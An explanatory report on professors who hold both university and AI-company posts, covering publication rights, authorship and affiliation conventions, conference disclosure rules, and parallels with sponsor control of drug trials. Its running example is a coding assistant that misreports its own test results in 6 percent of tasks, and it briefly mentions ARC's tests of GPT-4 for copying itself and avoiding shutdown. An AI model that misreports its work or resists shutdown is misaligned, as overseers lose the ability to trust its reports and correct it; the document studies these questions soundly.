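Suppose the researcher who studied the coding assistant is a tenured professor. She works four days a week at the company that makes it and supervises doctoral students at her university on the fifth. She wants to publish her finding that the assistant misreported its tests in 18 of 300 tasks. What she may publish depends mostly on what she used to get the result.

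If a researcher with both posts used customers' logs or an unreleased version of the company's model, she is in the same position as any other employee. The company normally owns the work, its review applies, and it can refuse to let her publish. Tenure doesn't help much, since her university can't order the company to release its logs. If the company dismisses her, the university can keep employing her, but she will still lose most of her pay.

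If she instead buys access as any customer can, runs the tasks on university computers and pays for them from a public grant, the company has no data to redact. Universities generally let faculty publish what they like and keep the copyright in their papers, though they often claim patents and sometimes software.

Her company contract may still apply to this work in two ways. If she chose those 300 tasks because she had seen internal tests fail on similar ones, the choice could reveal confidential information. Technology companies also commonly claim inventions that staff make in the company's line of business, even on days when they don't work for it. California law protects inventions that employees make on their own time with their own equipment, but not ones that relate to the employer's business. A tool that detects false test reports from the company's own assistant relates to that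 business.

The forms a researcher signs can decide who owns a result. In the late 1980s Mark Holodniy, a research fellow at Stanford, visited the biotechnology company Cetus to learn a laboratory technique. He had agreed to assign his inventions to Stanford, but Cetus had him sign a visitor's agreement that immediately assigned them to the company. Stanford later patented an HIV test that grew out of the work and sued Roche, which had bought that part of Cetus's business. The appeals court held that Cetus's wording took precedence over Stanford's, and in 2011 the Supreme Court rejected Stanford's argument that federal funding gave the university automatic ownership. A professor who signs a company's standard forms on her first day could easily give away inventions she had already promised to her university.

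A paper that uses both public and company material is the hardest to publish. Suppose the public test gives the 6 percent figure and the company's logs show that customers run into the same problem. The company might approve the test and refuse the logs, but it will want to read the whole manuscript first, which delays the test results she could have published alone. She would do better to finish and release the public test before opening the logs, although that paper would be weaker because 300 invented tasks are less convincing than evidence from real customers.

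The researcher's students can publish what they find through public access if they have signed nothing with the company. Students who intern there or work with its logs will normally sign the same confidentiality terms as the staff. Universities generally expect doctoral theses to be public, so a chapter based on those logs may never count towards a student's degree. A six-month hold on publication also harms students more than the researcher, because they need papers to get their first job.

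A doctoral student may never learn that a supervisor with a company job steered him away from a question. Funding can influence students' choice of questions openly. In LeCun's announcement of new academic hires, Facebook (2018) offered to support doctoral students working with its researchers or on topics of interest to its lab.

The university's main tool is a conflict-of-interest plan. US rules for research funded by the National Institutes of Health give the most detailed model, and many universities apply something similar to all their staff. Under those rules, company pay and shares worth more than $5,000 over a year count as a significant interest if they relate to the professor's university work. If the university decides the interest could directly affect the funded research, it must manage the conflict. It can make the professor disclose the tie in every paper and talk, appoint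 an independent monitor, change the research plan, take her off part or all of the study, or require her to reduce or end the financial tie.

A sensible plan for the coding paper would have a colleague with no ties to the company score the 300 runs without knowing which product produced them, and would give each student a second supervisor. None of this binds the company. The university has the most power when it first decides whether to let her work there. It could refuse unless the company accepts the terms universities ask of sponsors, above all that the company gets no veto.

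It is hard to find out how often universities insist on protecting the right to publish. The Daily Princetonian (2019) carried a defence of Google's AI lab in Princeton which accepted that agreements must protect professors' right "to publish their results at will". When Matthews (2018), in *Is the academy too close to Silicon Valley?*, asked DeepMind whether it limited what its joint appointees could publish, a spokeswoman said only that the company didn't influence whom they collaborated with elsewhere. Murray Shanahan, who combined a chair at Imperial College London with research at DeepMind, had worried about losing the freedom to say what he liked, but said "so far, so good" after a year at the company.

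### The 2018 dispute over Facebook's model

By September 2018 Facebook had hired at least a dozen AI researchers into dual roles, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* (2018). Three computer science professors, Ben Recht, David Forsyth and Alexei Efros, argued in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters" that the practice harms students and holds back research and innovation. Yann LeCun, who spent 80 percent of his time at Facebook, had argued for dual roles in a July announcement and in interviews.

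LeCun argued that dual affiliates go on teaching and advising, and that Facebook's millions for their universities let them spend less time raising money. This works well for students when a professor gives the company one day a week, but badly when the company gets 80 percent of the professor's time. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, told Matthews that professors there work with five to ten graduate students. For a professor with ten students and one university day a week, an hour with each would fill that day before any teaching.

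Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, suggested a 50-50 split for this reason. In BloombergQuint's *Tech Giants, Gorging on AI Professors Is Bad for You*, Carnegie Mellon professor Ariel Procaccia also favoured split posts, provided that professors carry out their usual academic duties. The complaint continues in Milanfar's *The Prestige Flywheel*, contrasting today's "dual-hat" culture with the old academic lab, which he describes as a long apprenticeship.

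Facebook presented its dual-affiliation model as the alternative to poaching. LeCun told GeekWire that the company took only one or two people from each university, while Uber had taken about 40 from Carnegie Mellon in 2015. UIDP's *The Evolution and Impact of Joint Faculty Employment in University-Industry Collaborations* (2024) makes a similar case for companies in general. The effect on students depends on what the professor would otherwise have done, so LeCun and his critics could both be right about different professors. Students gain one day a week with a professor who would otherwise have left completely, but lose four days a week with one who would have stayed.

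LeCun wrote that Facebook's AI researchers control their own agenda, and Malik agreed. Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon doubted that corporate labs work this way. He told Axios that an academic might ask how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might ask whether people who post sad things use the product for longer. This difference can arise without the company forbidding any questions.

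Malik said Facebook didn't hold researchers back from publishing results that reflected poorly on it. Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge researcher at the centre of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, told Matthews that in its work with outside academics, Facebook clamped down on publication after a 2014 paper about manipulating users' moods brought it bad press. Kogan had reasons to resent Facebook, but both men may have been right, because he was describing its user data, not its AI lab.

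Later events have mostly supported the critics on this point. The Decoder reported that Meta, formerly Facebook, tightened review at the same lab in 2025. LeCun has since left to found his own company and is still a professor at NYU (World Economic Forum's *Yann LeCun*). His promise of openness seems to have been sincere, but it described a company policy, which the company could change. He still had an academic post when he left, though, which is one of the better arguments for keeping one.

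LeCun compared dual affiliation to the way professors of medicine, law and business work. But a professor of surgery usually has her second job at a teaching hospital, which doesn't make the drug she is testing. A closer comparison is a professor on a drug company's payroll, and medicine has developed many rules for that case. James Williams, a former Google strategist then at Oxford, told Matthews that universities hadn't yet shown the same sensitivity about technology money. The Max Planck Society, Germany's basic research network, doesn't allow joint appointments.

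Every critic Axios interviewed wanted companies to pay for academic research through chairs, fellowships and grants. That would solve the problem of professors' time but leave them dependent on company money.

### What studies of departures and moves have measured

The most cited study of professors leaving for industry is Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2022). They searched LinkedIn for AI professors at North American universities and found 211 who joined or founded a company between 2004 and 2018. One did so in 2004, compared with 40 a year in 2017 and 2018. Of the 211, 141 left academia completely and 70 kept a university post. The true numbers are probably higher, since a check at four universities suggested that the search caught about 71 percent of AI professors.

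Gofman and Jin then compared students' start-ups at universities that lost larger and smaller shares of their AI faculty, adjusting for lasting differences between universities and for changes from year to year. Where tenured departures were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5 percent fewer graduates founded AI companies, and those companies raised about 20 percent less early funding. The effect came from professors who had left four to six years before the students graduated, often before they enrolled. Start-ups in other parts of information technology showed no such effect, so a general decline at those universities is an unlikely explanation.

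There's fairly good evidence that students lose something when AI professors leave. This evidence bears less directly on the 2018 dispute, because the main measure counts professors who kept a university post the same as those who left. Simon Business School's *The AI brain drain* listed the difference between the two groups as a question for a later draft. The study's outcome is companies founded, so it doesn't show whether professors with company jobs report different findings.

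A newer and much larger study, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), linked publication records to US Census employer data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary. Over roughly the same period, the pay of the top 1 percent in industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year, while top academic pay rose from $301,000 to $392,000. From about 2017, academics also began earning a growing share of their income from second jobs. This is the closest thing to a national measure of dual work, though the second job could be at an AI company, a hedge fund or another kind of employer.

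Researchers who moved permanently to industry wrote 65 percent fewer papers a year on average and took out far more patents. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, found a similar drop with a different method. They tracked about 150,000 computer scientists and compared those who joined one of six large technology firms with those who took tenure-track academic jobs. Five years after the move, the first group was publishing about 57 percent less relative to the second. They cautiously estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result.

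They also tested how firms find these people. A leading AI conference publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, so they could compare authors whose papers had scored about the same. Acceptance raised an author's chance of moving to one of the big firms by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. A doctoral student who publishes well is therefore quite likely to be talking to companies whose products he might otherwise study.

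Neither team measured whether unwelcome findings were more likely to go unpublished. Some of the drop in publications must be ordinary, since engineers have less reason to write papers. Miserocchi and colleagues found that researchers who moved to companies published less overall but produced more highly cited AI papers than before. The six firms they studied don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, which matter most for safety research.

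In *I, Google*, Yue (2023) studied 3,965 dual affiliates and their 77,847 papers. He compared papers that the same person wrote with a university team and with a company team, which removes most of the effect of differences in ability between researchers. Papers with company involvement got 12 to 44 percent more citations, depending on how he adjusted the figures. Yue attributes this to the companies' data, computing power and engineers. Some of the gain could also come from company publicity, or from researchers saving their best ideas for the team with the most computing power.

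He also found that the same people worked more on engineering and language processing with their company teams, and less on problems from medicine, biochemistry and physics. This is the best evidence for DeDeo's worry about who chooses the questions, and it comes from a study that is otherwise favourable to corporate research. But it concerns only the choice of topics, and a researcher working on a topic the company prefers can still report results that are unwelcome to it.

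Yue's method could test whether a company affiliation influences a researcher's findings. Someone could collect safety papers by people with two affiliations, have readers who don't know the affiliations rate each conclusion as reassuring or troubling, and compare each person's university papers with their company papers. A difference could have another cause, since company teams may study better-protected models, but it would be much closer to evidence of influence than counts of job moves or citations.

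### Company money without a company job

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 percent) had received a grant or award from one of these companies. When they also counted past jobs, internships and support as a student, the figure was 125 out of 148 (84 percent).

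These percentages exclude professors who published too little about their funding to be classified, which was 118 professors for the grants question. The true share with company grants would be 29 percent if none of those 118 had them and 73 percent if all did. Abdalla and Abdalla called the lack of information their biggest obstacle and asked for every researcher to post complete funding details online.

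They were especially concerned about professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 with known funding, 19 had company grants, or 58 percent, the same share as for all AI professors in the sample (48 out of 83). This suggests that companies fund AI professors in general, and that most people who study the ethics of AI are AI professors, rather than that companies went after ethics researchers in particular. When past jobs and student support are included, the share is higher in the ethics group (32 out of 33, against 75 out of 85), though the groups are small and overlap.

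The paper compares all this to the tobacco industry, which paid for research for decades to protect its sales. The comparison is useful mainly for showing what evidence is missing for the technology industry. Historians know why tobacco companies funded the research they did because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents, which showed lawyers rejecting proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla say they can't prove any such intent among technology companies, but they argue that money shifts research anyway, through repeated friendly contact. One of them disclosed a past internship at Google. They also point out that Google once questioned a critical group's research, citing funding from Oracle, a rival.

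The survey shows many ties, but it counts a single internship ten years earlier the same as a current grant, and it does not measure what anyone concluded.

The most direct evidence of an effect on what academics say publicly is an admission by Moore, who was then a full-time dean and had earlier spent eight years at Google. He told Matthews that he wouldn't make statements against a specific company unless he knew it was doing something really bad. If a company merely frustrated him, complaining in public made no business sense, because it was usually part of a bigger relationship. He was talking about public comments, not research papers, and professors may well be more willing to criticize a company when they have a result to report. But a coding assistant that misreports 6 percent of its tests probably wouldn't meet his standard of "really bad".

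## What do author lists, affiliations and disclaimers tell a reader?

Readers of a safety paper almost never see the contracts behind it, so they have to use the author list, affiliations and any footnotes or disclaimers to guess who did the work and who might have wanted a particular result. AI researchers follow fairly loose conventions for listing authors and affiliations, so two papers with similar bylines can come from very different arrangements.

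### Names and their order

The first author of an AI paper has usually done the most work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who led the group. At a company, the last author may also be the manager who decided whether the others could spend time on the paper. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, calls the first author "typically the primary contributor" and doesn't let authors change who comes first after the submission deadline.

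Many papers break the convention that author order reflects contribution. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the design behind today's language models, has a footnote stating that all eight authors contributed equally and that their order is random. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models has more than 3,000 authors, and the initials of the first few dozen spell out a slogan about the models. The online archive arXiv, where most AI papers first appear, explains in its guide to *Title and Abstract Fields* that the order of names doesn't have to reflect contribution.

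The rules on who counts as an author are stricter. *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires every author to meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to answer for its accuracy. If a company lawyer rewrites the conclusion of the coding paper, she may have more power over the final version than any author, but she isn't listed as one because she did none of the research. The policy lets authors acknowledge approval by "stakeholders or subjects", which might cover an employer, but doesn't require them to.

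Policy papers often have looser standards for authorship. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) lists co-authors from universities, think tanks and several AI companies. According to a footnote, some had contributed detailed feedback or attended a workshop on the draft, and being an author "does not entail endorsement of all claims". A reader who finds an OpenAI employee in the list therefore can't conclude that the employee agrees with any particular sentence, let alone that OpenAI does.

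### Interns, fellows and people who have left

*Attention Is All You Need* lists eight authors. Aidan Gomez appears under the University of Toronto, with a footnote explaining that he did the work while at Google Brain. Illia Polosukhin, who had left Google, has a similar footnote but no affiliation. A reader who counts affiliations would credit Toronto with an eighth of a paper that came out of Google and leave Polosukhin's share uncredited.

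A "work done while at" note usually means that the company paid the author and supplied the computers, and that its publication rules probably applied. But authors add these notes by custom. Under arXiv's policy on *Identity and Affiliation*, a claimed affiliation should be current, and misrepresenting one can lead to permanent suspension. Suppose one of the coding researchers leaves the company in May and posts the paper in June. She should list her new employer, and unless she adds a footnote, the company that owned her data and reviewed her draft may not appear beside her name.

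Fellows' affiliations are harder to interpret. When Anthropic announced its fellows programme in 2024, it said fellows would work full time with its researchers and receive a stipend and a research budget, but wouldn't officially be its employees. A fellow could reasonably be listed under the programme's name, under a home university or as an independent researcher, and the company's influence on the choice of research question would be the same in each case.

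### Evaluators inside a company's document

The system cards that companies publish with their models usually list the company as the author. This makes sense for work by hundreds of people and makes clear who is responsible, but it also means that no individual researcher has vouched for any particular result.

Outside evaluators can be named in a company's document without controlling how it describes their work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, released in March 2023, named the outside experts who had tested the model and noted that their participation "is not an endorsement" of the company's plans. It also summarised tests by METR's predecessor team at ARC, which had found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI chose the wording and context, but ARC published its own account within days, so readers could compare the two. When an evaluator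 publishes nothing, readers have only the company's summary, and the evaluator gets no credit under any of the usual ways of counting papers.

### Dividing one paper between two institutions

Suppose the coding paper has two authors who work for the company, one who works for a university, and the professor with posts at both. How much of the paper belongs to the company?

*Field-normalized citation impact indicators and the choice of an appropriate counting method* (Waltman and van Eck, 2015) sets out the main options. Consider a paper with four authors, two at a company, one at a university and one at both. Under full counting, the company and the university each get a credit of 1. Under author-level fractional counting, each author has an equal share of 0.25, and the author with two affiliations splits it between them. The company gets 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.625, and the university gets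 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375.

Some studies count only the institution that each author lists first. If the professor puts her university first, each side gets 0.5. If she puts the company first, the company gets 0.75.

| Method | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 |
| Fractional, by author | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Fractional, by organisation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First-listed affiliation, professor puts university first | 0.5 | 0.5 |
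| First-listed affiliation, professor puts company first | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| First author only, when a company employee comes first | 1 | 0 |

Waltman and van Eck generally prefer to divide credit by author or by address. In their example, a paper has nine authors at one organisation and one at another. Dividing by organisation gives each organisation half the credit, although the one with nine authors probably did most of the work. Dividing by author gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

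Dividing by author still counts the professor's two posts equally. If she works four days a week at the company, a split by time would give the company 0.7 and the university 0.3. *Mathematical reflections on modified fractional counting* (2025) discusses a method that divides the number of times an institution appears beside authors' names by the number of authors. For the coding paper, this would give the company 3/4 and the university 2/4, which adds up to more than one paper. The article avoids the problem by setting aside authors with several affiliations.

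These choices may not matter much in large rankings. *Highly-cited papers in Library and Information Science (LIS)* (2015) ranked institutions in several ways and found mostly minor changes in their positions. The choices matter more to someone judging a single paper, because the company's share of the coding paper ranges from 0.5 to 1 in the table although the work is the same.

Removing names changes the result much more. If the company made its two employees take their names off, as Google demanded of its staff on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, only the professor and her university colleague would remain as authors, and the university's share would rise from 0.375 to 0.75. If the professor also left out her company post, that share would be 1, and the paper would look purely academic even though the company's staff had done about half the work. A company that only wants to distance itself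 from a paper could use a disclaimer instead, which would keep the tie visible.

### What studies of affiliations have found

Multiple affiliations have become common. Hottenrott, Rose and Lawson (2019), in *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia*, examined 22 million journal articles from 40 countries. The share of authors listing more than one institution rose from about 10 percent in 1996 to 16 percent in 2019, when almost one article in three had at least one such author. In computer science, the share of articles with such an author doubled over the same period, from 12.3 to 24.6 percent.

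Few of these second affiliations were with companies, even in computer science and engineering. Most dual affiliations combined two universities, or a university and a research institute or hospital. The figures probably understate dual posts in AI, because the study covered journals, while AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. The database may also have missed small companies.

A second affiliation doesn't always mean that the second institution contributed to the paper. Hottenrott and colleagues found that multiple affiliations grew faster in most countries that had introduced competitive funding for elite universities. The increase was 11 percentage points larger in France and Norway than in countries without such schemes. Universities rise in rankings by being credited with more papers, and one way to get that credit is to offer affiliations to people who work elsewhere.

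Their example has a university with four researchers, a college with three and a research institute with two, and each researcher writes one paper. If two of the university's researchers add the institute to their bylines, full counting gives the institute four papers and puts it ahead of the college, although no new papers have been written. Fractional counting would give each institution three papers.

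Studies of company influence in AI use a cruder measure. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* counts any paper with at least one company-affiliated author as an industry paper. By that definition, 16,226 of 58,687 papers on language processing (27.65 percent) were industry papers, and the share peaked at 36 percent in 2022. Only 1,574 of them had company authors alone, so about nine in ten were mixed, like the coding paper. A paper by one company intern and ten academics therefore counts the same as a paper by ten employees and one academic.

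The coders for *The Elephant in the Room* (2023), a study of large technology companies in the same field, looked up where each author worked and used the paper only if that was unclear. They marked anyone with both academic and industry posts as "DUAL", even without an official joint appointment. This catches jobs that authors left out of their bylines, but the coders recorded people's current jobs, so someone who wrote a paper as a student and later joined a company would count as industry.

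### What disclaimers leave out

A disclaimer could clarify whether anyone besides the listed authors could change the text, who paid for the work, and who is responsible for it, since a byline leaves these unclear. Common wordings differ widely in which of these points they cover.

| Wording | Could someone else change the text? | Who paid? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University blog: "This article gives the views of the author" | Unclear | Unclear | The author |
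| US National Science Foundation grants: opinions "do not necessarily reflect" the foundation's views | Unclear | The foundation, at least in part | The authors |
| Former CIA officers: views are the author's, and the agency reviewed the text for classified information | Yes, for a stated purpose | Unclear | The author |
| Medical papers: the funder "had no role in study design" or the "decision to publish" | Not the funder | The funder, named alongside | The authors |
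| METR's 2025 post on GPT-5: OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it | Yes | Unclear | METR |

The first wording comes from a post about the affiliation study, LSE's *The global rise in academic authors reporting multiple institutional affiliations* (2021). AI company employees use this kind of disclaimer most, often as "views are my own". It means readers shouldn't treat the text as the employer's position. This protects both the employer and the employee, who can give an opinion without speaking for thousands of colleagues. For a similar purpose, ACL's policy requires authors who express political opinions to state that ACL doesn't endorse those opinions.

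"Views are my own" doesn't imply that nobody interfered with a paper, though people often read it that way. Suppose the company's lawyers cut the 6 percent figure from the coding paper and the authors agree, because the alternative is no paper. Everything left in the text is still the authors' sincere opinion, so the disclaimer is true. It doesn't cover what was removed, and company review mostly works by removing things. Review and the disclaimer can appear together, as in the CIA's version, which states both that the views are the author's and that the agency reviewed them.

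The phrase "do not necessarily reflect" is weaker still, because it remains true when the author's views and the employer's are identical.

A useful disclaimer for the coding paper would be specific, for example: "Three of the authors work for the company that makes this assistant. The company paid for the tests and reviewed the paper before submission. It asked us to remove the prompts and did not ask us to change any results." The company would have to agree to the disclaimer, and a company that had demanded changes to the results would probably refuse to disclose that.

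### The rules at NeurIPS, ICML, ACL and arXiv in 2026

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, send papers to reviewers without the authors' names, as ACL's conferences do. This limits what authors can disclose before a decision. ICML, for example, tells authors to leave acknowledgements and grant numbers out of the version that reviewers see.

| Venue | What authors must declare | When | Who can see it |
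|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Funding and related financial ties from the past 36 months, apart from the primary affiliation | In the final version of an accepted paper | All readers |
| ICML | Financial or other substantive conflicts that people could reasonably think influenced the paper | At submission, with a summary in the final version | Senior organisers first, then all readers |
| ACL | Relevant affiliations and relationships | At submission | The organisers, in confidence |
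| arXiv | Current affiliation, if they give one | On posting | All readers |

NeurIPS (2026) has the most detailed disclosure rule. Authors must list any financial relationship broadly relevant to the work, whatever the amount. Examples in its *Funding Transparency Statement* include part-time jobs, sabbaticals, fees for advising a start-up and donated hardware. The professor who lists her university first would have to declare her company job, and a researcher who left the company two years ago would have to declare that past job. The two full-time employees needn't declare their employer, because it already appears next to their names.

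ICML's rule fits the coding paper best. The conference's *Peer-review Ethics* gives the example of industry funding for work that "evaluates or promotes the funder's product". The authors would have to tell the programme chairs about such funding at submission. Reviewers wouldn't normally know, although the chairs can share limited details if they think a conflict matters to the evaluation. Readers would get a brief statement if the paper were accepted.

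ACL asks for the information but doesn't require authors to print it. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* pointed out that the same researchers have to declare their interests when they publish in academic journals, and suggested a simple statement or checkbox. ACL is much stricter about security flaws. Authors who publish a new way of attacking a model must first try to warn its developer and allow at least 30 days, and must record whom they contacted, when, and when they got a response. They don't have to record whether the developer also employed them or edited the paper.

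arXiv asks for least. Its *Policies for Format Requirements* cover references, type size and margins, but not funding or competing interests. This matters because many company papers appear there and never go to a conference.

No venue in this group asks whether an employer reviewed the manuscript or could have blocked it. Cahill and colleagues come closest by requiring authors to get any permission they need before submitting. The company has finished its review of the coding paper by the time ACL receives it, and the rule leaves no public record of that review.

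Readers can often look authors up on OpenReview, the website that these conferences use to manage reviewing. NeurIPS requires authors to keep a public history there of all their affiliations, including a consulting job that takes one day a week, and can reject a paper if a profile is out of date. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to ACL's conferences, also rejects papers for inaccurate affiliation histories. The organisers use the profiles to keep colleagues from reviewing each other. The profiles are probably also the best public record of dual posts in AI, though few readers will check them before reading an abstract.

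### Do authors follow such rules?

The best evidence comes from research on social media, which depends on some of the same companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records, looking for funding, employment or joint work with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the period covered by each journal's disclosure policy. It found such a tie for 49 percent of the papers, but only 20 percent showed one anywhere in the text, including the affiliations. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie.

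Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. The most common tie was earlier joint work with a company's employees, and many researchers wouldn't consider a co-author a competing interest. The study also counted a grant from Google as a tie on a paper about Facebook. But its search of public records missed a lot. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared such records with the CVs of journal editors, the records showed only 14 percent of the years in which companies had funded the editors. The true share of papers with a funding tie could therefore be higher than the study found.

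Of the papers handled by academic editors, 35 percent had an editor with a recent tie to one of the four companies. The published papers disclosed none of these ties, and a reader who checks only the authors would miss them.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that Meta's research blog named more than a thousand people who had received its funding or fellowships, but that a search found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company. The first figure counts people and the second counts papers, so the gap is only suggestive. More tellingly, some authors named their industry funding and then declared no competing interests in the same paper. They had disclosed the money, so they probably just didn't think it could affect their work.

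Writing about AI policy has a similar problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* at least showed its authors' company posts, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) complains that five of the seventeen people who wrote a prominent article on AI regulation didn't disclose theirs. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI start-ups. Legislators reading the article might not have known about these jobs, though specialists may well have.

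Some fields are only now writing disclosure rules. In July 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender led a petition for philosophy journals to require conflict of interest disclosures, because philosophers now have many more connections with industry than they did five years ago, according to UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026). O'Connor also co-wrote the social media study.

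### Does disclosure change how people judge research?

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 American doctors short summaries of trials of invented drugs. They varied how well each trial was designed and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the government's National Institutes of Health, or gave no funder. The doctors were more willing to prescribe drugs from better-designed trials. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the government.

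The doctors applied this discount equally to well-designed and poorly designed trials, so the label didn't help them work out which company trials deserved more scepticism. If readers of AI papers react the same way, a careful study by company researchers will lose as much credibility as a careless one, and the company will have less reason to pay for careful work.

Readers who discount a company's findings can also adjust in the wrong direction. The company's researchers have reasons to report a low rate of false test reports, so when they report 6 percent, a sceptical reader should suspect that the true rate is higher. A reader who simply trusts company papers less might instead conclude that the problem isn't real. The disclosure helps only if readers also ask which result the company would have wanted.

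Journal reviewers seem to react less than the doctors did. John and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, ran an experiment at a medical journal with 1,480 submitted manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the authors' full disclosures gave the papers almost the same quality scores as reviewers who didn't. This suggests that ICML loses little by hiding conflicts from reviewers. But it also raises doubts about disclosure itself, since trained reviewers who saw the information seem to have made little use of it.

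Disclosure can also change the behaviour of the person who discloses. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who were paid more for accurate estimates suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who were paid more for high estimates suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 when the estimator did.

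The estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not enough. Their estimates averaged about $18, compared with about $17 for those who didn't know, so the warning left them slightly more influenced by the biased adviser. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect, and that they feel freer to exaggerate once they have given fair warning.

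This effect should be weaker for a research paper than for advice about a jar of coins, because researchers have reputations to protect and other people can repeat the public part of the coding study. But nobody outside the company can repeat a test that used its private logs, so a reader of that result is in much the same position as the estimator.

Disclosure may do more good before the research starts. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that when advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict of interest, those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. A professor who would have to mention her paid advisory role at a start-up in every NeurIPS paper may decide that the fee isn't worth it, but a company's full-time employees can't avoid the conflict without leaving.

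## What did sponsor control do to the medical literature?

Doctors who read drug trials are in much the same position as readers of AI safety papers. A company often paid for the work and may have had the right to change or stop the paper, and the paper seldom mentions that right. Medical researchers have done more to find out what difference this makes. They have obtained some of the agreements and, for one group of drugs, compared the companies' findings with what journals published.

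### What the contracts allowed

A drug company usually writes a protocol, the detailed plan for a trial, and pays doctors at many hospitals to enrol patients and follow it. An ethics committee has to approve the protocol first, and many protocols state who owns the data and who may publish the results.

In 2006, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues in Copenhagen and Oxford examined Danish protocols for 44 company-initiated trials that committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. They used Danish protocols because they couldn't get access to British ones, according to Gornall (2009), in *Industry attack on academics*. In 22 of the trials, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. Another 18 had other limits, such as having to let the sponsor review the manuscript. None of the published articles mentioned these limits.

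Little had changed ten years later. The blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006) reports that of 44 protocols from 2004, 61 percent gave the sponsor ownership of the data or approval of the manuscript, and 32 percent had other limits. The Danish drug industry's trade body publicly attacked the researchers and formally accused them of scientific misconduct. The Danish committee that hears such complaints later cleared them.

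These totals combine the right to review a manuscript, which most universities accept, with the right to reject it. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, tried to count the two separately in a much larger sample of protocols that committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. The protocols' wording was so ambiguous that they merged the categories. Of 456 protocols that mentioned a publication agreement, 393 (86 percent) gave the company the right to review or reject papers.

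Readers usually couldn't tell from an article whether the sponsor had restricted publication. Kasenda and colleagues were able to read the publication agreements for 268 published trials, and 197 of the articles (74 percent) didn't mention the agreement. Twenty-five articles included a statement suggesting that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction. The company could also influence a paper through its own employees, since two-thirds of all the articles had at least one as an author.

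A more recent Danish study, *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021), counted each of the sponsors' powers separately. It used freedom of information requests to get the files of 42 trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Publication limits applied in 29 of the 32 trials that companies fully sponsored and in one of the ten that they partly supported. The sponsor could review papers in 30 trials and delay them in 21. In 13 trials, the investigators had to comply with the sponsor's comments, which comes close to a veto, because the sponsor could ask them to remove the main result.

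None of the consent forms told patients about the limits, although many people join trials to help advance medicine. The researchers themselves had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the files, so they couldn't publish detailed examples.

Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed all 122 accredited US medical schools, and administrators at 107 answered. According to ScienceBlog's *Survey of academic medical centers' standards for clinical-trial agreements with industry* (2005), 93 percent said they wouldn't let a sponsor block publication of results, and 89 percent wouldn't let it revise the investigators' manuscript except to protect its own information. Nearly all would let a sponsor review a manuscript for a limited time, most often up to 60 days.

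That is hard to reconcile with Denmark, where sponsors owned the data or could approve the manuscript in at least half of the trials. American schools may have been stricter, or administrators may have described better standards than they enforced. A company refused by one school could also take its trial to another, and Mello and colleagues worried about this "forum shopping".

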